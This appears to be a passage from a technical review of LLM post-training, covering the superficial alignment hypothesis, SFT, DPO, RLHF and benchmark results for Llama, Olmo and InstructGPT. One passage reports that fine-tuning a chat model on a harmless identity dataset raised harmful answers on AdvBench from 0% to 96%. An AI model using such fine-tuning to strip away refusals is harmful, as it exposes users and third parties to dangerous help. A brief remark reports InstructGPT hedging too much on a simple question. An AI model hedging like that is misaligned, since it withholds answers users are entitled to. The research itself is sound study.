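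For recent base models, however, nobody outside the developer can generally rule out a contribution from such text. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) makes this point about the Llama and Mistral families, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean example of a model before alignment. Some developers include such text on purpose, as Olmo 3's did in midtraining. A good answer from the Olmo 3 base model to a three-example prompt would therefore not show what a model can learn from ordinary web text.

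*Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes very small models, one with about 29 million parameters, that were pretrained entirely on instruction dialogues. The researchers trained from scratch on 1.485 billion tokens from three datasets that others had assembled for SFT, using the ordinary next-token objective, and then ran SFT on another 323 million tokens. The model from the first phase is a base model by the usual definition, even though it has trained only on conversations with an assistant.

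## Tests of the claim that post-training changes only style

Prompted base models and LIMA show that a passable assistant takes little adaptation. The superficial alignment hypothesis concerns what that adaptation consists of. Zhou and colleagues propose that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, their term for later training, teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They infer that "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a base model.

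### Knowledge, capabilities and format

An early critique on the forum LessWrong, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, called this wording a bit vague and argued against the corollary instead, because a hypothesis is false if anything it implies is false. But the corollary is also hard to refute, because it sets no threshold for "sufficiently". "Knowledge" is unclear because a model may be able to state a fact but not use it in an argument.

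If a capability is anything a model could possibly produce, post-training can never add one, because a base model already gives nearly every string some probability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes counting only what a model can reach in practice with a limited budget of samples and computation. By this definition, post-training elicits a capability when it makes a reachable behaviour more reliable, and creates one when it brings a new behaviour within reach. Which behaviours count as reachable depends on the budget. A base model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts will usually fail if it gets one try, but has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100.

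Format is difficult to separate from ability, because working step by step is both a way to lay out an answer and a way to get it right. Even if format means only putting the final answer where the grader expects it, its effect varies greatly between tests. Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, tested the base model Qwen 2.5 7B on the MATH-500 problem set. It scored 4.2% when they required the prescribed format and 61.8% when they used looser rules to find the answer. After SFT on maths solutions it scored 93.6%, so the looser rules alone accounted for about two thirds of the improvement. On harder competition problems, the base model scored 0.2% under the strict rules and 4.8% under the looser ones, against 47.9% after SFT, so the looser rules accounted for only about a tenth of the improvement.

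### Adding training examples

If post-training taught only a format, scores should stop rising once the model had learned it. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested this by running SFT on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models with increasing amounts of data. They trained for one kind of task at a time: maths, coding, following instructions, or multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. In every case the scores roughly followed a power law,

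P = a × D^(1/b)

where P is the score in per cent, D is the number of training examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The formula gives 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after the full 7,500. Ten times as much data multiplies the score by 10^(1/b), which is 1.35 here but only 1.10 for coding, where b is 23.43. The law has to break down eventually, since the maths curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples.

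The results offer some support for both sides. Scores were still rising at 7,500 examples, but models had already reached more than half of their final score at 100. The curves of different base models also never crossed, so better base models kept their advantage throughout SFT.

To find out what the extra examples taught, Raghavendra and colleagues collected the wrong answers that Llama 3 8B gave before training and after 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. GPT-4o checked each answer for reasoning errors and for departures from the right format, which was a chain of sub-questions followed by a marked final answer. Format errors fell with the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning errors kept falling. Reasoning errors accounted for more of the variation in total mistakes (r² of 0.98 for maths and 0.99 for multi-hop questions) than format errors did (0.93 and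 0.83). These correlations are weaker evidence than the error counts because they compare only four levels of training. Most wrong answers to a maths problem also contain faulty reasoning, so total mistakes and reasoning errors would rise and fall together anyway.

Pairwise comparisons can favour the less accurate model. Llama 3 8B answered 14.7% of GSM8K problems correctly after SFT on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and 46.5% after SFT on 1,000 GSM8K examples. When GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using the judging prompt from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA-trained model in 84.4% of cases and the maths-trained model in 0.24%. Much of the early support for the hypothesis that post-training changes only style came from comparisons of this kind, which may themselves reward style.

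Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether a model can gain knowledge after pretraining. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the cutoff for Llama 3 8B's pretraining data, and wrote a direct question and a multi-hop question about each. SFT on the events raised the base model's accuracy on the direct questions from 8% to 65%, but these questions were also the training prompts. On the multi-hop questions, which it had not seen, accuracy rose from 12% to 37%. A copy trained first on older multi-hop questions and then on the events reached 55%. SFT can therefore add facts and improve the way a model uses them. This refutes the version of the hypothesis that the researchers set out to test, in which all knowledge comes from pretraining, but it is compatible with the original wording by Zhou and colleagues, who wrote "almost entirely".

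Hassid and colleagues skipped pretraining and gave models with random weights about 100 billion tokens of SFT on maths or code. A 14B model trained this way solved 51% of the programming problems in one version of LiveCodeBench on the first attempt, compared with 60% for the same design with full pretraining. On competition maths, a 7B model scored 27% without pretraining, 39% after pretraining on 10 billion tokens of general text, and 48% with full pretraining.

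These results contradict the strongest statements of the hypothesis. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), for example, concludes from a successful SFT run on 1,000 reasoning examples that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. But Hassid and colleagues used about 130,000 times as many tokens as LIMA, in subjects that require little knowledge of the world. Even with full pretraining, their maths and code models each did poorly at the other subject. At that scale, SFT teaches much of what models usually learn in pretraining, so the results don't contradict Zhou and colleagues' claim about small amounts of ordinary assistant data.

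### Changing only the output layer

Another approach is to limit where in the network post-training can act. A transformer processes the text through a stack of layers, which combine information from different tokens into a list of numbers, h. A final matrix W then turns h into a score for every possible next token. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, froze everything in the base model except this last step:

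scores = (W + ΔW) × h

Chen and colleagues trained ΔW to minimise the KL divergence between the base model's next-token probabilities and those of the finished chat model. Since h stays the same for a given text, ΔW can change which token the model picks but not how it combines information from the text. They call what ΔW can learn "superficial knowledge". They trained it on about 3,100 questions from four test collections and evaluated it on other questions from the same collections.

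| Model | GSM8K correct | TruthfulQA true and informative | AdvBench harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7% | 34% | 66% |
| Llama-2-7B, new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 23.0% | 68% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6% | 23% | 80% |
| Llama-2-13B, new output layer | 22.6% | 55% | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 32.4% | 71% | 0% |

TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions, and AdvBench consists of openly harmful requests. The new output layer removed all the harmful answers and brought the models' scores on a toxicity test to zero. On GSM8K it recovered 53% of the chat model's gain for the 7B model and 62% for the 13B model. On TruthfulQA it recovered 94% for the 7B model and 67% for the 13B model. With Mistral 7B it recovered only a quarter of the gain on GSM8K, and harmful answers fell from 92% to 12%, compared with 6% for the official instruct model.

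Refusal needs so little change because the two models differ most at the start of an answer, and the new output layer nearly eliminated the difference over the first ten or so tokens. Lin and colleagues also found that the difference was greatest at the start. Once an answer opens with an apology, the base model can continue it as a refusal. The base model's h must also already contain enough information to tell these harmful requests from ordinary ones. The safety test was easy because its 100 requests were blunt and came from the collection used in training, so the result may not extend to requests whose harm is hidden.

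Arithmetic is different, as one of Chen and colleagues' examples shows. A customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and got $203. With the new output layer, the model found the correct subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The chat model got the right total, $694. Training the new output layer got the model to write out the steps, which brought it much closer to the answer, but the frozen layers did not reliably carry out the computation needed for the last sum.

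Whether changing one layer counts as superficial depends on whether one measures the change by its depth in the network or by its size. In Llama-2-7B, that layer's matrix has about 131 million weights, or 2.1 billion bits at 16 bits each.

### The shortest program that reaches a score

Early arguments for the hypothesis used different measures. LIMA needed few examples, URIAL needed no change to the weights, and other methods changed only a small fraction of the weights. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts all of these on one scale, measured in bits.

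A task T consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task at a score δ is

C(T, δ) = the length in bits of the shortest program whose average score is at least δ

A second quantity, C(T, δ | θ), is the length of the shortest such program when it can also use a model's weights θ, which don't count towards its length. Subtracting C(T, δ | θ) from C(T, δ) gives the information the model contains about the task. A program that solved grade-school maths problems without a model would need to contain everything required to understand English and plan a calculation. With a model's weights available, it might need only a good prompt. The hypothesis then becomes that, for many useful tasks, C(T, δ) is large but C(T, δ | θ) is small.

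No general procedure can find the shortest program, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper bound on the shortest length. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built such programs in three ways. A prompt program stores a compressed prompt and places it before each question. A data program stores compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs. An adapter program stores a small set of extra weights trained in advance and attaches them to the model. A program's length includes its Python script but not standard software libraries.

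The compression uses the model's own predictions. A token that the model assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and 6.6 bits at 1%, so text to which the model already assigns high probability takes little space. A token's size in bits is its SFT loss in different units.

Suppose the stored text averages 1.5 bits per token. Suppose also that the adapter consists of 64 small pieces with 8,192 weights each, which is the minimum for adapting 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 with the common LoRA method. The programs would then have roughly these lengths:

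| Program | Script | Stored content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with two worked problems, 300 tokens | 3,704 bits | 300 × 1.5 = 450 bits | 4,154 bits |
| Data, 1,000 problems of 200 tokens | 3,000 bits | 200,000 × 1.5 = 300,000 bits | 303,000 bits |
| Adapter, 64 pieces | 8,000 bits | 64 × 8,192 × 16 = 8,388,608 bits | about 8.4 million bits |

If the prompt program scores 50% and the other two score 60%, then C(T, 60% | θ) is at most 303,000 bits, or about 38 kilobytes. The adapter program is longer, so it does not lower this bound. For a score of 50%, the bound is 4,154 bits.

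Without adaptation, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, much of it probably the script, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and a program of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) raised it to 78.4%. For English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo 3 7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 22.6 to 34.4. These base models came from the end of the first pretraining phase, before midtraining, so the instruction data in Olmo 3's midtraining mix cannot explain the results.

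Vergara-Browne and colleagues then compared models with random weights, base models and post-trained models. Olmo 3 7B's best score on GSM8K was 1.1% with random weights and 67.6% after pretraining. To reach its best score, the base model needed a program of about 5 million bits for GSM8K and 25 million for IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. The base version of SmolLM3, a 3B model, needed 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes, for GSM8K. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to either model's scores. Post-training also raised the best scores, with SmolLM3's rising from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K. These results suggest that pretraining makes a good score possible and that post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it.

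The 6.2-gigabyte figure probably overstates what SmolLM3 needed. It matches the size of all the model's weights at 16 bits each, so the program presumably stored a complete fine-tuned copy. The full GSM8K training set takes only about 30 million bits, so a program that stored it and repeated the fine-tuning exactly would reach the same score with less than a thousandth of the length. Both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, so part of the drop in program length for the finished models may reflect practice on these tests.

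### Lambert's objection

According to Lambert, RLHF had a reputation around 2023 as "just style transfer", meaning that it changed tone, length and layout without adding new abilities. He considers the superficial alignment hypothesis the strong version of this view. In *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, a 2025 post in the newsletter Interconnects, he wrote that the LIMA study had some important intuitions right, but for the wrong reasons. A few thousand examples can raise scores on chat tests without helping on harder tasks, which is why Meta would not train its own chat models on LIMA's data alone. Lambert considers post-training far from superficial because reinforcement learning on maths problems can also teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning, and its scores then rise on a range of other reasoning tests.

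Lambert nevertheless agrees with much of the hypothesis. In The RLHF Book, he argues that the base model determines most of the final model's potential and that post-training extracts it. He compares the base model to a Formula 1 chassis, which a team keeps for a season while improving the rest of the car. In one of his examples, new post-training alone raised the average benchmark score of OLMoE, a small open model, from 35 to 48. He accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but thinks it is often safer to assume that the model was exposed to them in pretraining.

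Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that both Lambert and Raghavendra et al. read the hypothesis as predicting that performance reaches its maximum after very little training. Their own definition includes a target score, so a task can require few bits at one score and many more at a slightly higher one. For Olmo 3 32B on GSM8K, going from 72.2% to 78.4% took 275 times as many bits, and longer programs brought no substantial improvement. The power laws and the short programs are therefore compatible.

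This reply is convincing within its scope, but it resolves less than it seems to. Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial or what score counts as high, so their measure gives a curve of score against program length but no way to decide whether the hypothesis holds. The measure also ignores the effort of finding the program. Reinforcement learning might take weeks to discover a way of reasoning that a short prompt or a few examples could then describe, and the measure would count only the length of that description. Lambert's objection is largely about that effort. According to the RLHF Book, reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% as many as pretraining, and post-training's share of computation has grown since.

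### Small changes with large effects

A short program can still greatly change a model's behaviour. If a base model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and can write both helpful answers and refusals, then the rule "help with harmless requests and refuse harmful ones" differs from its opposite by one bit. Even a refusal that the base model would produce only once in a million samples takes about 20 bits to select, since 2²⁰ is about a million.

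Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on a small dataset about the model's identity that contained no harmful requests. The share of harmful answers on AdvBench rose from 0% to 96%, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed, going from 46.5% to 46.6%. Adding a single matrix trained to imitate the original chat model reduced the harmful share to 8%.

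A small amount of training data can also reverse a model's judgements. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked language models whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers could recover the answer from the models' internal activity, but the models used this information poorly in their own answers and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Laubrock then added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to the fine-tuning data. The model got better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but its ranking of chat messages reversed.

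Task complexity can miss such changes because it relies on an average score. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a program that handles the other 999 well but helps with the dangerous one still scores 99.9%. Someone concerned with safety would need to define the dangerous requests as a separate task.

These tests also don't show how much of the change comes from SFT and how much from preference optimization. Raghavendra and colleagues used only SFT, as did Hassid and colleagues. Chen and colleagues copied a chat model that had been through both SFT and RLHF, so ΔW mixes the effects of the two. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared base models only with the final versions, after all post-training stages. Their training answers for IFEval came from an Olmo 3 model that had been through reinforcement learning, so even their SFT programs may carry some effects of reinforcement learning.

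Li and Liu add that one cannot tell from the label "SFT" or "reinforcement learning" alone whether training elicited a capability or created one. Researchers could separate the effects of the two stages by measuring program lengths for the same model after SFT and after preference optimization. The Allen Institute for AI has released Olmo 3 checkpoints from both stages.

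## Helpfulness when a stage is added or removed

The most direct way to find out what preference optimization adds to helpfulness is to compare a model's answers before and after that stage. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, and the Allen Institute for AI has published scores after each stage for its Olmo models. Other researchers have left out SFT or varied the ratio of demonstrations (example answers to imitate) to comparisons in the training data.

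### InstructGPT before and after RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al.) compares four versions of GPT-3 at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters: the base model, the base model with examples in its prompt, a model trained with SFT, and a model trained with SFT and then RLHF. To choose the prompt, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for good ones, and the one with the highest reward model score was used. Labellers judged answers to requests from customers whose data was not in the training set. The base model did worst, followed by the prompted model, the SFT model and the RLHF model. Training mattered more than size, since labellers preferred the 1.3B model with RLHF to the 175B base model.

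The table shows how often labellers preferred the 175B InstructGPT to other GPT-3 versions of the same size. FLAN and T0 are collections of academic language tasks written as instructions.

| Compared with | InstructGPT preferred |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on labellers' demonstrations | 73% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 after SFT on T0 | 79% |

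InstructGPT's 73% win rate against the SFT model corresponds to a lead of one point in reward under the Bradley-Terry model, so RLHF made a substantial difference even after SFT. InstructGPT beat the prompted model about as often. With margins of error of 4 points for the prompted model and 2 for the SFT model, we can't tell from these rates which of the two was better, although labellers ranked the SFT model higher overall. The kind of demonstration also mattered. The FLAN and T0 models were trained on about a million examples each, but won only 30% and 27% of comparisons with the SFT model, which was trained on about 13,000 demonstrations.

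The comparison between SFT and RLHF is uneven because the RLHF stage used about 12 times as much computation and added 33,000 prompts with ranked answers. Labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, yielding 6 to 36 comparisons. Some of the gain may therefore come from more data and computation of any kind. On the other hand, Ouyang and colleagues chose their SFT checkpoint by its reward-model score, so the SFT baseline benefited a little from the comparisons. They also checked whether the model had merely learned the tastes of the labellers who trained it. A separate group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

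InstructGPT followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3 did. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the input, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures combine the effects of SFT and RLHF. InstructGPT also hedged too much, probably because of the comparison data. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could predict this accurately and listed several possible outcomes. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows.

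RLHF also lowered scores on several academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing some of GPT-3's pretraining text into the RLHF stage reduced these drops without much effect on labellers' preferences. A stronger KL penalty worked less well.

### Scores after each stage of open recipes

Tülu 3, the Allen Institute's 2024 recipe, runs SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in that order. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), all three stages carried over easily to the institute's own base models. In *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025), Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues isolated the DPO stage by running SFT on the Tülu 3 data for two base models, then DPO on five public sets of comparisons with the same training settings. The table gives scores in per cent before and after DPO on the Tülu 3 comparisons.

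| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | Qwen 2.5 7B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 62.3 | 63.5 | 72.4 | 73.1 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 46.8 | 56.8 | 51.6 | 54.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 72.5 | 80.4 | 68.1 | 78.0 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 76.2 | 79.5 | 71.3 | 76.8 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 12.1 | 22.7 | 36.2 | 43.1 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 57.9 | 67.2 | 72.7 | 80.5 |
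| Average of 14 tests | 50.1 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 59.6 |

DPO added about a point on MMLU and several points on most of the other tests. None of these tests uses a judge's preference, so DPO did more here than make answers more pleasing. But the gain depended heavily on the data, so any figure for DPO's contribution is specific to the dataset used. For Llama, the average rose by 3.9 points with the Tülu 3 comparisons and by only 0.1 with a set about code. The code set raised HumanEval by 13 points and lowered the score on a science test, ARC-Challenge, by 10.

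Olmo 3 adds a measure of chat quality, AlpacaEval 2, with scores adjusted for answer length. The table shows results for its Instruct models, which answer without a long chain of reasoning. The 32B model is the updated version, Olmo 3.1.

| Test | 7B SFT | 7B DPO | 7B RL | 32B SFT | 32B DPO | 32B RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
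| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |

DPO produced all of the improvement over SFT on chat, and reinforcement learning reversed part of it. Mathematics scores improved at both stages. On AIME, DPO added 15 points to the 32B model's score and reinforcement learning added 35. Knowledge scores changed much less, and the 7B model finished below its SFT score on PopQA. Ettinger and colleagues found that repeated runs typically vary by about 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and 0.2 on MMLU, so the 32B model's 10-point drop in chat is far larger than the usual variation between runs.

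The SFT scores in this table are an unusual baseline, however. SFT for the Instruct models started from the SFT version of Olmo 3 Think, the line trained to reason at length before answering. That version scored 94.4% on MATH at 7B. Further SFT on answers without reasoning traces produced a model that scored 65.1%, so DPO may have partly restored an ability that the previous stage had suppressed. DPO also introduced a new teacher, Qwen3 32B, which produced many of the chosen answers, while the SFT answers came largely from other models.

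The Think models provide a cleaner comparison. Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7B SFT model with DPO, with reinforcement learning, or with both in sequence. The scores are averages over ten tests, mostly of reasoning, mathematics and code.

| | Without reinforcement learning | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

DPO adds an average of 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 with it. The difference is only 0.4 points, so the credit given to each stage hardly depends on which is counted first. On AlpacaEval, the model trained with DPO stayed ahead of the one without it throughout reinforcement learning, but on the mathematics test Omega, both ended at about the same score. These results come from single runs, and the reinforcement learning lasted only 1,000 steps.

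Longer reinforcement learning can lower chat quality while improving other abilities. The 32B Think model scored 69.1 on AlpacaEval after SFT and 78.6 after DPO, then 74.2 after 750 steps of reinforcement learning and 69.1 after 2,300. Between steps 750 and 2,300, its score on IFBench, a test of unfamiliar formatting constraints, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. In a smaller experiment, training only on precise instructions lowered AlpacaEval scores. Adding general chat requests, with a language model judging the responses, prevented the decline.

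None of these tables includes the base model, because the Olmo 3 team tested base models on a different set of tasks. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports results for the base and post-trained 7B models on the same tests. On WildBench, which uses difficult requests from real users, the base model scored −2.0 and the final Instruct model scored 6.1. On GSM8K, the base model answered 56% of problems correctly, Instruct 80% and Think 93%. A judge preferred stories by the final Instruct and Think models to those by the base model more than 97% of the time.

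Karouzos and colleagues also tested models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, with no SFT or DPO. These models scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K. Their stories won about half of the comparisons with the base model's stories, so reinforcement learning had not made them better writers. Karouzos and colleagues point out that none of the rewards concerned creative writing.

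Developers also order the stages differently. According to Laubrock, the 2026 open model Apertus 1.5 8B goes through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and then a final alignment stage. Its DPO stage therefore starts from a different kind of model than DPO in Tülu 3 or Olmo 3, and that alone might change what DPO contributes.

### Dividing a budget between demonstrations and comparisons

InstructGPT and the Olmo models received a fixed amount of SFT before preference optimization. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) varied that amount. They set totals of between 100 and 20,000 training examples and gave SFT all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of each total, with the rest being comparisons for DPO. They trained separately for summarization, helpfulness, following precise instructions and grade-school maths, in more than 1,000 runs. The main models were Llama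 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, using them all for SFT worked best. With more examples, it was best to make a larger share of them comparisons, often about three for every demonstration. The same pattern appeared with KTO, another preference optimization method. For maths, though, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone.

In one of their results, training on 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations for SFT and 3,750 comparisons for DPO) did about as well on summarization, helpfulness and maths as training on 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons). The larger set had more of both, including 12 times as many demonstrations. Either the model learned almost nothing from the extra demonstrations that it would not also have learned from DPO, or they made it a worse starting point for DPO.

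These splits are based on demonstrations and comparisons costing the same. When Raghavendra and colleagues generated maths data with GPT-4o, a demonstration cost $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011. For human work, they cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a written answer and $0.67 for a comparison. At these prices, it is still better to spend most of a large budget on comparisons. SFT alone is the better choice for small budgets, or if demonstrations are much cheaper than comparisons.

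Leaving out SFT altogether gave worse results, especially in maths. DPO applied directly to the base model improved small models little or not at all. Larger models eventually got better at summarization and at following precise instructions, but improved only modestly in maths. Using less than 10% of the data for SFT before DPO raised performance on tests such as GSM8K by 15% to 20%.

To see why, Raghavendra and colleagues read 50 answers to GSM8K problems from models trained with different amounts of SFT. The base model often gave just a number or a short phrase, even when told to work step by step. After DPO on 10,000 comparisons, it reasoned in steps more often but still did not follow the required format. With 1,000 of those examples used for SFT instead, it learned the format and solved many more problems. They argue that worked solutions differ too much from what the base model usually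 writes, and DPO penalises departures from that model. Lowering β, which weakens the penalty, helped slightly with maths.

DPO's loss suggests a further reason, because it depends only on the difference between the changes in the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose β is 0.1, and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 1 and that of the rejected answer by 6. The margin is 0.1 × (−1 + 6) = 0.5. The margin and loss would be the same if the chosen answer had gained 2 and the rejected one had lost 3, but here the chosen answer is only 37% as likely as before, and the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair. SFT's loss, by contrast, falls only when the demonstrated answer becomes more likely. A few hundred demonstrations can therefore establish a format that thousands of comparisons fail to teach, particularly if both answers in each pair already use it.

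The study covers models under 10 billion parameters, each trained for a single task. GPT-4o judged the summaries and the helpful answers. A general assistant has to learn many formats at once, so it may need more demonstrations than these results suggest.

### What a comparison adds to a demonstration

Once a model can write in the right format, it can learn things from comparisons that it does not learn from imitation. Ettinger and colleagues tested this. Each of their comparisons for the Think models paired an answer from Qwen3 32B with one from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B. They trained one copy of their 7B model to imitate the stronger model's answers and another, using DPO, to prefer those answers to the weaker model's.

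| 7B model | Average of ten tests | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| More SFT on the chosen answers | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| DPO on chosen and rejected answers | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

DPO and SFT used the same chosen answers, so DPO's advantage cannot come from a better teacher model. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that SFT failed because these answers were worse than those the model had already learned from. That is hard to confirm, since Qwen3 32B, which wrote them, averages 83.2 on these tests. But the loss functions do explain how the same answers can help with DPO and hurt with SFT. SFT raises the probability of everything in an answer, including its weaknesses, while DPO mainly reinforces what distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one, which here came from a model averaging only 35.1.

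DPO also increased the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts. By Li and Liu's definition, DPO therefore brought new behaviour within reach at a budget of 32 samples.

The size of the contrast between the chosen and rejected answers matters more than the quality of the chosen answer. When the Olmo 3 team built comparisons for the Instruct models, they first replaced the judge and the models writing the answers with newer, better ones. The resulting model did worse than one trained on the older comparisons. The team's explanation is that nearly all the answers were now good, so the model could learn little from comparing them. They then included answers from weak models in every set and always used the worst answer as the rejected one. They describe these changes as critical to the quality of the data.

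Comparisons can also target the mistakes a model tends to make. Most of the answers that InstructGPT's labellers ranked came from earlier versions of the model after SFT, so the labellers were marking mistakes it had actually made. A demonstration written by a person seldom contains those mistakes. Training on it makes them less likely only indirectly, because raising the probability of the demonstrated answer leaves less for all the others. The OLMo 2 team also included answers from its own SFT models among its comparisons.

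Demonstrations can introduce bad habits. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports removing SFT examples that mentioned a date cutoff because they were associated with models that invented cutoffs and began answers with "As an AI language model". A preference comparison could discourage the same habit without anyone finding its source, but only if the judge noticed the habit and preferred an answer without it.

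### Length, style and noisy judgements

Judges don't reward usefulness alone, and longer answers tend to look more thorough to them. Even a slight bias towards length can have a large effect after training. Suppose two answers are equally good, but judges choose the longer one 60% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a reward advantage of 0.4. Training to the optimum under a KL penalty with coefficient β multiplies the odds of the longer answer by exp(0.4 / β), which is a factor of 55 at β = 0.1. A judge with the same bias will then score the new model higher.

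Ettinger and colleagues observed that the usual ways of collecting comparisons often make answers too long. They took steps to reduce this bias in the data for the Instruct models and reported length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval. The adjustment makes it less likely that length alone explains the doubling of the 7B model's chat score, but it does not correct for a judge's preference for a particular tone or layout. The gains in mathematics are less open to this objection because a program checks the final answer. Longer solutions may still have raised those scores, but only by producing more correct answers.

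Many comparisons are also weak evidence of which answer is better. Djuhera and colleagues scored the pairs in their five datasets with a separate reward model. In four of the datasets, its scores matched the recorded choice in only 70% to 80% of pairs. Some pairs contained nearly identical answers, so the choice between them may have been arbitrary. The researchers then selected pairs by request quality and reward score. Their combined set was 30% smaller than the Tülu 3 comparisons and produced better results on key tests.

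The labels may be right even where the reward model disagrees with them. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some labellers' choices predicted the others' choices with 70% accuracy. Disagreement in a fifth to a third of cases seems normal for this kind of judgement. Preference optimization therefore learns from an average over people or models with different tastes, and style may be one of the few things on which they consistently agree.

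Training data that resembles the tests is another source of doubt. Karouzos and colleagues searched the Olmo 3 post-training data for strings of 13 words or word pieces that also occur in their tests. The overlap was between 7% and 30% for HumanEval, IFEval, WildBench and two MATH subsets, and at most 2% for nine other tests. Improvements on the first five may partly reflect familiarity with the problems, although they found the same patterns in tests with little overlap.

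### Generalisation and lost variety

A helpful assistant has to handle requests unlike those in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although more than 96% of its training data was in English and little of it concerned code. GPT-3 could do these things too, but needed more careful prompting. Ouyang and colleagues gave examples rather than measurements, and they compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, so the result does not show whether SFT or RLHF was responsible.

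Olmo 3 reports results on IFBench, which uses formatting constraints that the models did not train on. DPO raised the 32B Instruct model's score from 29.7 to 36.3 but lowered the 32B Think model's from 37.0 to 34.4. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for meeting other constraints, raised both scores. DPO evidently does not consistently generalise better than SFT, at least for this kind of request.

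Preference optimization also has a reputation for making answers more alike. According to Karouzos and colleagues, an earlier study by Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and across prompts. To find out which training stages reduce variety, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks. They measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, using numerical representations from another language model. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored.

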